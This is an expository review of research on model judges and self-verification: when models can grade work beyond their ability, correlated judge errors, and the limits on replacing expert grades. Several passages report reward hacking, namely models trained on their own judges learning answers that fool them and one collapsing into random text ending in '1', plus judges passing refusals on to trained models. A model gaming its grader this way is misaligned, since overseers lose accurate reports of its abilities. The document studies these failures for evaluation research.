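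Sometimes a simpler check is enough. One mathematics question asked for a general formula, and the official answer looked plausible. Calculating the first few cases directly gave different numbers, so the official formula was wrong. A model could do those calculations, but thinking of them and finding the right formula, n(n + 1)/2, took some knowledge of the subject.

Among the questions that failed the first check, more than a third of the official answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers usually judged the answer "uncertain", because the question relied on unstated conventions or they lacked the right specialism. The researchers kept all 689 unresolved questions in a separate set and labelled each with the kind of expert who might be able to settle it.

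## Why a model's judgement of its own work weakens at its frontier

Models helped to find the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam, but experts made the final decisions. It would be much cheaper to let a model decide alone. The argument against doing so near the model's frontier has three premises:

- Without a reference answer, grading an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing one.
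- A model that lacks this knowledge when it solves a task also lacks it when it grades, so it makes the same mistakes in both roles.
- Training on a grader's scores favours whatever errors the grader misses.

If all three hold, a model's grades are least reliable on the tasks it can't do, and training on those grades makes matters worse. The main objection is that some answers are much easier to check than to find.

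### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is how much a model gains by choosing among its own answers instead of giving just one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define it with two accuracies, each averaged over a set of questions:

generation accuracy = chance that a single answer is correct

verification accuracy = chance that the answer chosen from n attempts is correct

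The gap is the second minus the first. If it is positive, the model's choices contain information that its single answers don't, and training can use that information.

A model can choose by scoring each answer or simply by taking a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three attempts are:

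10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

The gap is +0.08. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of being right, the same calculation gives 0.16, so the gap is −0.14. Voting therefore raises accuracy when the model is usually right and lowers it when the model is usually wrong.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win a vote among a model's repeated attempts with far less than half the total. If the model is right 30% of the time and its errors are split evenly among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 7%. Voting fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, and extra attempts then make that wrong answer more likely to win.

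### Grading without a reference answer

Here is a question from a finance test. Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. How does the lease affect her accounts for 2023?

The international accounting standard IFRS 16 allows the cost of leasing low-value items to be spread evenly over the lease. The $21,000 total comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months to December. She has paid $3,000 of this, so she records the remaining $4,875 as owed. An expense of $3,000 would seem reasonable to a grader who didn't know the rule, but a grader with the reference answer only has to look for the right figures.

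*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 such questions with answers, which took about an hour each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older test, MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers first corrected the 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned.

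Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure. The finance professionals labelled the responses to their own questions. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict, then used five of the models as judges. In one version of the test, the judge picked the correct response from a pair containing one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels on the kappa scale (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

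| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it couldn't answer, no reference | Questions it couldn't answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer itself. The pattern was similar when judges graded one response at a time. For example, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the others.

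Judges seem to have trouble grading questions they can't answer because they lack the answer, though these questions are presumably harder and might also be harder to grade. Giving the judges a reference answer restored most of the agreement on the same questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could even grade better with human references than the much larger GPT-4o could without them.

A wrong reference is worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answers as references lowered its agreement in the paired test from 0.30 to 0.16. Who wrote the reference matters less than whether it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average agreement was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed, and 0.46 with no reference. An expert could therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing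 one.

These judges date from 2024, and current models could probably answer most of the questions and grade the answers well. That would fit the pattern, which depends on whether the judge can answer a question, not on how hard it is in general. The pattern is only a tendency, since Llama's 0.39 is well above chance. Judges can sometimes spot a bad answer without knowing the right one, for instance when it contradicts itself.

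### The same mistakes as solver and grader

Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges showed *self-preference*, on average passing more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. The difference was largest when judges had no reference or used their own. This could be because the misunderstanding that produced an answer also makes it look right, though a judge may also just favour its own style. Human references reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

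Using a different model as the grader helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and often they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are accurate overall, or if they share a developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Harder questions changed the similarity only slightly, so they don't explain the trend.

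Even picking judges from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The earlier result about developers came from models answering multiple-choice questions, while this one came from models judging which response people preferred, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Either way, a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it seems. Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of cases will both be wrong on 4% of cases if their mistakes are independent, and on 20% if their mistakes are identical.

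Using a different kind of judge may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to give verdicts. Even when the language models reasoned at length, they made nearly all of the errors that one of these models had made confidently. However, some of the "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters or unwritten conventions, and the data can't separate these explanations.

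### What training does with a grader's mistakes

Random grading mistakes slow training down, but a grader that consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer is more harmful, because training makes that kind of answer more common.

Zhou (2026) showed this with grade-school mathematics problems in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered the problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained to favour the kind it had accepted. The problems would normally be easy for the model, so Zhou made it answer in a format that suppressed reasoning. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key that the judge never saw. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%.

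A little algebra explains why low accuracy is so dangerous:

share accepted − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false accept rate − accuracy × false reject rate

The false accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the limit is about 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured an overstatement of 73.5. In a test where the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the limit was 16 points and the overstatement was 9. Most answers to tasks at a model's frontier are wrong, so the judge can overstate accuracy by a large amount on these tasks.

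After training, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and no more elaborate. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers. A Llama model's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's rose from 76% to 92%. The rate for a panel of three models from different families, any of which could veto an answer, rose from 44% to 55%. In a control run that rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the overstatement barely changed and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward had caused the problem.

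Zhou's remedy resembles a blind solve in that the judge must commit to its own answer before comparing it with the one it is grading. This reduced false accepts from 72% to about 1%, and using it during training prevented the problem. Simply telling the judge to recompute the answer had not worked, because the answer it was grading influenced its calculation.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works well here because it could solve about 93% of these problems when it reasoned. If a judge can solve a problem only 10% of the time, it will reject a correct answer about nine times in ten, because it will be comparing that answer with its own wrong one. Near the frontier, committing first would mostly replace false accepts with false rejects, which is safer but leaves very little to learn from.

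### Training on a majority vote

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and they treated its most common answer as correct. Each attempt got a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise.

Training without the real answers worked surprisingly well at first. On two of the three problem sets, the model improved about as much as one trained with the real answers. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever set it had trained on.

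The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on separate tests rose for about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward the model gave itself suddenly jumped. The model had learned to produce nearly random text followed by the final answer 1 for every problem. Because all its attempts then agreed, it scored almost all of them as correct. A second model, Qwen3-14B, also collapsed on this set, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on one of the easier sets after enough training.

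The researchers found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They could stop training at the right time, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak.
- They could take the votes once, before training, so that the model couldn't change its own targets.
- They could train on only the easiest third of the problems.

Stopping training before it collapses requires some real answers. Fixing the votes in advance makes training stable, but wrong votes are never corrected. Training on easy problems worked best. The model became about as accurate as one trained on the whole set with real answers, and it didn't collapse in three passes through the data. But this method avoids problems at the model's frontier. The model already agreed with itself about 90% of the time on the easy problems, so it may have had little reason to change, and the researchers note that longer training could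 still cause a collapse.

Models don't learn to exploit every flaw in a grader during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge that accepted any answer outside the required box, right or wrong. A model seeded with unboxed answers began exploiting the flaw at about step 150, after the judge had accepted some 300 of them. A model without the seeding produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. A flaw is therefore most dangerous when the model already makes the matching mistake fairly often, as it does when the solver and the grader share a misconception.

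Judges can also pass on excessive caution. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a doubt several judges share to some degree can become a consistent refusal in the model they train, and that using a jury doesn't prevent this.

### Whether models can learn to check better than they solve

An early study of the gap was fairly encouraging about scale. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models score their own answers and discard those with low scores, then measured how much accuracy improved. On mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing. For larger ones, the researchers divided the gain by the room left for improvement:

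relative gap = (accuracy after selection − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

With a suitable scoring method, this grew steadily with the computing power used in a model's initial training.

Other tasks didn't follow this pattern. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point at every size. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, including Qwen2-72B, which went from about 9% to 26%. Checking a finished Sudoku is easy in principle, but the smaller models apparently couldn't apply the rules reliably enough to benefit.

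The gain fell when the researchers kept the same checker but used stronger solvers, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. When models repeatedly trained on the answers they had selected, the gap nearly vanished after two or three rounds. Their answers also became less varied, possibly because the models couldn't recognise correct answers that they rarely gave.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can learn to check solutions. They trained three small models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately the models then judged another model's solutions.

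| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

One study concludes that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. The results clearly support this for the two smaller models, but the largest learned to check almost as well from training to solve as from training to check. Models trained only to check became about as good at solving as those trained to solve, and the largest did this using roughly a quarter as much text per problem. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave better average results than training only to solve.

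This training relied on reference answers to determine which judgements were right. Chen and colleagues also dropped every question on which all of a model's attempts had failed, because such questions "typically exceed the current capability of the model". The experiment shows that a model can become better at checking work on problems it sometimes solves, but not how to train a checker for problems that the model never solves and nobody has answered.

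Models can be slightly better at checking facts than at recalling them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models generally learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could answer a question about it. With more training, they could usually do both, and the gap closed.

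Leading models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. The model had apparently seen the scores often enough to recognise many that it couldn't recall. Neither recall nor recognition was ever fully reliable for winning lottery numbers, which few websites repeat. More reasoning effort made little difference, because a model can't work out a score it has never learned.

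This seems to conflict with the tiny gains on trivia that Song and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they had models check their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the statements to check. A model's own wrong answer is probably the one it rates as most plausible. Another likely reason is that the gap appears only when a model has seen a fact a moderate number of times, so an average over many facts could hide it.

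Larger models gained more from checking in mathematics, but with facts, the gap between recognising a correct answer and producing one closes as a model learns to answer. Recognition gives a model some ability to grade slightly beyond what it can produce, but it doesn't help with knowledge the model never acquired. It can also mislead. For example, after learning that a fact had changed, the models often accepted both the old answer and the new one.

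Leading models can also share gaps in their knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave the correct past closing value of the S&P 500 share index more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same values more than twice as often as chance would predict.

### Combining many weak graders

The main reply to the argument is that a grader can sometimes be useful without being able to solve the problem, as with Sudoku. Many graders that are individually unreliable may also be reliable together if they have different weaknesses.

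*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for this. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. A system called Weaver then combined the verdicts of 33 graders, a mix of model judges and *reward models* (models trained to score answers).

A simple average would give bad graders too much influence, so Weaver estimates how accurate each one is. It does this mostly without knowing the right answers. For any two graders, it counts how often both accept the same answer. If their mistakes are independent, this should equal:

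P(both accept) = c × a₁a₂ + (1 − c) × b₁b₂

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, a₁ and a₂ are the graders' chances of accepting a correct answer, and b₁ and b₂ are their chances of accepting a wrong one. Weaver estimates c from known answers to about 1% of the questions. With enough pairs of graders, it can infer every grader's accuracy and give more weight to the more accurate ones.

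The table compares Weaver with taking the first answer, majority voting, and a perfect grader, which would find a correct answer whenever the 100 included one.

| Test | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College (university subjects) | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
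| MMLU Pro (harder questions on many subjects) | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

Weaver's average gain over the first answer was 19 points, which brought Llama level with o3-mini, then a much stronger reasoning model. Weaver widened the gap as Shafayat and colleagues define it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say Weaver shrinks the gap because they define it as the distance from a perfect grader. That distance was about 20 points with voting and about 4 with Weaver.

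Weaver's results are a serious objection to the claim that models can't grade beyond their own ability. On GPQA Diamond, Llama's first answer was wrong more often than right, yet the graders usually picked a correct one from its answers. Stronger graders don't fully explain the result, because a version with only small models also beat majority voting by about 13 points. Weaver also kept improving as Llama wrote more answers, long after majority voting had levelled off.

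But in the same experiment, having a model check its own work alone made little difference. A self-verification method that also used 100 answers stayed within a point of the first answer's accuracy on all four tests. Weaver's benefit came from combining graders with different strengths, and its calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. Graders that share mistakes agree more often than independent graders would, so Weaver will tend to overrate them. Adding graders brought smaller and smaller gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard examples. It might help to give less weight to agreement among graders with correlated errors, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests.

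It also matters that the answers being judged usually included a correct one. Weaver had trouble on AIMO 2024, a set of harder mathematics problems, because few of the answers were correct. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what it would accept out of 100 answers.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
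|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. It still helps in the last row, raising the share of correct answers from 2% to 16%, but a model trained on the accepted answers would learn mostly from wrong answers. In practice, the grader would probably also become less accurate as the questions got harder, as the judges in *No Free Labels* did.

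All four of Weaver's successful tests use exam-style questions with short, settled answers, and three are multiple choice. Drafting a task or judging a consultant's report is different because a hundred attempts may all leave out the same thing. This is probably why sampling extra rubrics barely helped on RubricBench. Combining graders is promising when their knowledge differs and at least one candidate answer is right. When all the graders lack the necessary knowledge, it has to come from an expert or from a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

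## How far a model judge can replace expert grades

If model judges agreed with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, paying the experts would be hard to justify. In *No Free Labels*, judges did badly at grading finance questions they couldn't answer themselves, but those questions had settled answers. Judges look better at first on long professional work, where experts often disagree.

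### Professional work with no single right answer

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which would take an expert about seven hours each on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared finished pieces of work without labels showing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour.

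OpenAI, which built the test, also trained a model to make these comparisons. This grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The difference looks small, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so there isn't much room between a useless grader and an expert. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each expert finds it with probability a, and all mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

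a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

If an expert grader is right about 82% of the time, an automated grader that agrees with that expert 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time, so it would make roughly 40% more mistakes than the expert. This calculation is crude, because some comparisons are ties and others depend on taste, but it shows that disagreement among experts can make a weaker grader look nearly as good as they are. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

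In a more recent test, a model judge agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their careers in Europe. A question about dismissing staff in Germany, for example, might require a plan that involves the works council, which represents employees. Six models answered every question, and their answers averaged about 7,500 words.

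Two experts graded each answer. They scored five qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, from 1 to 5. They also checked the answer against 5 to 10 requirements from the question's author and ranked all the answers to the question. The grading took more than 4,000 hours. The best model, Fable 5, met the pass mark on only 56.9% of the questions. Experts also answered 33 of the questions and met the pass mark 92.4% of the time.

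A model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then graded the same answers in the same three ways. Arnal and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the judge and an expert. Ignoring ties, this means two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about two-thirds of the time, and the judge and an expert nearly three-quarters.

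Arnal and colleagues think this result is misleading because the judge's scores are more extreme than the experts'. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Kendall's coefficient depends only on the order of the answers, although more extreme scores may produce fewer ties. A simpler explanation is that each expert adds a lot of personal taste to a shared standard, so a steadier grader can agree with either of two experts more than they agree with each other. The result is good evidence that the judge can rank answers, but its scores are less trustworthy, as the table shows.

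| Model | Quality score: experts | Quality score: judge | Checklist: experts | Checklist: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts. But compared with the experts, it gave the best models higher quality scores and the worst models lower ones, and it applied the checklist more strictly to every model. An answer passes if it averages at least 3 for quality and meets at least 60% of the checklist, so a stricter reading of the checklist could change many verdicts. A developer could use this judge to choose between two models, but not to claim that one does 57% of the work to a professional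 standard.

Even the judge's rankings relied partly on experts, because the checklists already contained what experts thought a good answer needed. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, and another might be more accurate or have different faults.

### Finding an error and still giving too many marks

Judges can also fail at grading answers to problems they could easily solve. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 mathematics problems. Leading models solve such problems almost perfectly. Four judges received the problem, a reference solution, a step-by-step marking scheme and the student's answer. The table compares their marks with an expert's.

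| Judge | Same mark as the expert | Two or more marks away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A second person marked 50 of the answers using the same scheme, matching the expert's mark on 82% of them and never differing by two or more marks.

One student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then use it to prove an inequality. The student rewrote 2 sin x cos x as 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave credit for the later steps because they followed correctly from the mistake, and awarded 11 marks out of 14. The expert gave 2, because under the marking scheme the error ruined the proof.

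Another student found the value that was supposed to make a sequence geometric (each term a fixed multiple of the last), but checked only the first few terms. The student also left out a term when adding up a series. Gemini identified both mistakes but gave 10 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini's mark differed from the expert's by at least two. In 26 of them, the main disagreement was about how severely to penalise a mistake. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, which Gemini tended to mark leniently, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

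These faults were hard to fix. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify the work before marking it, the share of answers with a mark at least two away from the expert's rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. With two marked examples from the same problem, Gemini and Qwen still matched the expert less than 40% of the time. Rewriting 72 badly marked answers in a tidier style left 89% of them badly marked.

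Lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain much of this, since the judges had the solution and found the error at least some of the time. They lacked the markers' sense of how many marks to deduct for each error, which a marking scheme evidently doesn't fully convey. A different examination board might agree with Gemini's judgment of the trigonometry, so part of an expert's contribution is knowledge of a particular profession's standards.

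The results are less worrying when the answers come from models. Mao and colleagues had several small models write another 224 answers, which experts also marked. Gemini gave the same mark as the experts on 67.6% of these answers and was two or more marks away on 12.8%. The models' mistakes were more alike and more predictable than the students', which may be why they were easier to mark. The comparison doesn't cover stronger models, which may make subtler mistakes.

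### Matching people who are not experts

The best case for replacing people comes from comparisons with non-experts. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested model judges against expert scores on several kinds of open-ended work. For two of these, three non-experts also graded the work. Administrative assistants graded persuasive essays by school students, and research assistants with little background in biology graded 48 long answers about laboratory techniques.

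The best judge was GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric in a single prompt. The researchers measured each grader's error as its average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale. GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 points lower than the non-experts', a statistically significant difference. On biology, it was 1.5 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the judge was over a thousand times faster and cheaper.

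With only three people per test, the results depend heavily on who they were. In biology, the plain averages differed by about 5 points, but by only 1.5 once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders. The answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small, old model, and the judge followed scoring guides written by biologists with doctorates. Checking a weak answer against an expert's list is much easier than deciding whether a strong answer is right.

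More elaborate grading methods mostly didn't help. On the essays and on a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, breaking the rubric into smaller weighted criteria increased the error of every judge Dev and colleagues tried. They recommend using judges to replace or assist non-experts, and checking the judges against experts before relying on them.

### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

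Even if a judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, its scores may reveal very little about a model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain why, using a simple case in which the expert and the judge each accept or reject every answer. They treat the expert's verdict as correct. Three numbers then describe the situation:

- b is the model's true score, meaning the share of its answers that are good.
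- p is the share of good answers that the judge accepts.
- q is the share of bad answers that the judge rejects.

The agreement rate and the judge's bias follow from these:

agreement rate = b × p + (1 − b) × q

bias = judge's average score − b = (1 − b) × (1 − q) − b × (1 − p)

Zhou used the bias formula to measure how far a judge overstated accuracy. A positive bias means the judge is too generous overall, and a negative one means it is too harsh.

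Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, and the judge is right about 88% of the good answers and 58% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would give these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 good answers | 792 | 108 |
| 100 bad answers | 42 | 58 |

The judge and the expert agree on 792 + 58 = 850 answers, or 85%. The judge accepts 834 answers, so it gives the model a score of 83.4% instead of 90%, a bias of −0.066. A developer who threw out everything the judge rejected would discard nearly two good answers for every bad one.

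An agreement rate of 85% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that accepted every answer would agree with the expert 90% of the time.

The next table compares three judges that all agree with experts on 85% of this model's answers. The last column gives the number of expert grades that 1,000 expert grades would be worth in combination with an unlimited supply of the judge's grades. (The method for combining them comes next.)

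| Judge | Good answers accepted | Bad answers rejected | Judge's score for the model | 1,000 expert grades are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad answer | 83.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 1,500 |
| The judge above | 88.0% | 58.0% | 83.4% | 1,160 |
| Accepts answers at random | 93.8% | 6.3% | 93.8% | 1,000 |

The random judge's score is closest to the true 90%, but its verdicts contain no information about the answers. The judge with the largest bias is the most useful, because any answer it accepts is certain to be good. A developer therefore cannot tell which judge to use from either the agreement rate or the size of the bias.

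Bias is most harmful when it varies between models. Suppose a judge agrees with experts 85% of the time on each of two models, whose true scores are 70% and 80%. If its mistakes on the first are all too generous and those on the second all too harsh, it will score them 85% and 65%, reversing their order. In general, an agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). To rank two models correctly when they are two points apart, the judge would need to agree with experts over 99% of the time, unless there is other reason to think its mistakes affect both models equally.

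A judge that is weaker than the models it grades is quite likely to rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and scores other models by how many of their answers match its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes and scores 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it shares only 5 mistakes and scores 85. Model B is more accurate but scores lower because it loses a point for each of the judge's mistakes it corrects.

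Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but a better model tends to get right most of what a weaker one does. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade ten of the best models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Llama's own accuracy was 79%, but the ranking its grades produced was badly wrong. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, ranked the models almost perfectly. With enough questions, random mistakes affect all the models similarly, while a real judge's mistakes can favour models that share them.

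### Correcting many judge scores with a few expert ones

A developer can measure a judge's bias by having experts grade a small sample, then subtract it from the judge's scores on a much larger set. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The basic version is:

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert score − judge score) on the small set

For example, suppose the judge accepts 83.4% of 100,000 answers. Experts and the judge both grade another 1,000 answers; experts accept 89.8% and the judge accepts 83.0%. The corrected score is 83.4 + (89.8 − 83.0) = 90.2%.

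On average, this method gives the right answer however bad the judge is, but it can be less precise than using the expert grades alone. With 1,000 expert grades alone, the typical error in the estimated score is about 0.95 percentage points. With the corrected score, it is about 1.2 points, because the judge and the experts disagree so often that the correction is hard to measure.

A better version gives the judge less weight:

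estimate = experts' average + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

In this formula, the judge's scores help correct for chance in which answers the experts graded. If the judge scores those answers lower than the rest, they were probably a slightly worse set than average, and the estimate should rise. The best weight in this example is about 0.30, so the estimate rises by 0.30 × 0.4 ≈ 0.1 points, to 89.9%. The typical error falls from 0.95 to 0.88 points.

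The benefit depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. If s is the judge's average score, the squared correlation is:

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (s(1 − s))

Here ρ² is 0.09 × 0.2116 / (0.834 × 0.166), or about 0.14. With unlimited judge grades, 1,000 expert grades give an estimate as precise as 1,000/(1 − ρ²), or about 1,160, expert grades would give alone. Having the judge grade another million answers wouldn't raise this figure, because the developer can estimate the judge's bias only from the 1,000 answers that experts graded. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other method that uses only these scores and is right on average does better.

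### The limit of two

The main theorem applies when the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge. If the judge's agreement rate is between 0.5 and b, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the correction can at most halve the number of expert grades needed. A developer who would need 1,000 expert grades without the judge would still need at least 500 with it, however many answers the judge grades.

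The condition compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's success rate, b. When the agreement rate is no higher than b, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers, so its rejection of an answer is weak evidence that the answer is bad. In the example, the model gave 100 bad answers and the judge made 150 mistakes. Even if the judge had caught all 100 bad answers, its 150 mistakes would all have been rejections of good ones.

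A model judge can nearly double the value of expert grades only when both the judge and the model being graded are nearly perfect and almost all of the judge's mistakes are rejections of good answers. If the model's true score is 90% and the judge agrees with experts 90% of the time, 1,000 expert grades combined with the judge's grades can be worth at most 1,800 expert grades alone.

The limit also holds for tasks beyond a model's frontier, where most of the model's answers are bad and b is below 0.5, because the correlation stays the same if "good" and "bad" swap places. For example, it holds when a model succeeds on 10% of tasks and the judge agrees with experts between 50% and 90% of the time. In that case, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are good answers, so its approval is weak evidence of success. The agreement rate a judge needs to exceed the limit is higher on the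 hardest tasks than on tasks that the model passes half the time.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades can save more expert grades. If the model is right at least half the time and the judge makes at least a fraction e as many mistakes as the model, each expert grade combined with the judge is worth at most 2/e expert grades alone. For example, if the model is right 60% of the time and the judge agrees with experts 90% of the time, the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes, so the limit is eight grades. The actual benefit would usually be much smaller. If this judge were equally accurate on good and bad answers, each expert grade would be worth about 2.7.

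The same mathematics gives a rough estimate of how much expert work GDPval's automated grader could save. If wins and losses were equally common, and the grader agreed with experts on 66% of each, ρ² would be about 0.10. A thousand expert comparisons combined with the grader would then be as informative as about 1,110 without it. Saving around a hundred comparisons of over an hour each would be useful, but experts would still have to do most of the work.

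### How the limit held up on older models

Dorner and colleagues tested their result on models that are now old. On MMLU, the benefit stayed below a factor of two except when leading judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often far below two, even when a stronger model graded a somewhat weaker one. On MT-Bench, where experts picked the better of two chatbot replies, the benefit of using GPT-4 as the judge came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

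They also tried having the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give the probability that each answer was right, which conveys more information than a yes or no. This helped consistently. The benefit slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was better than the judge. A version of the theorem covers such scores, with an adjusted definition of agreement.

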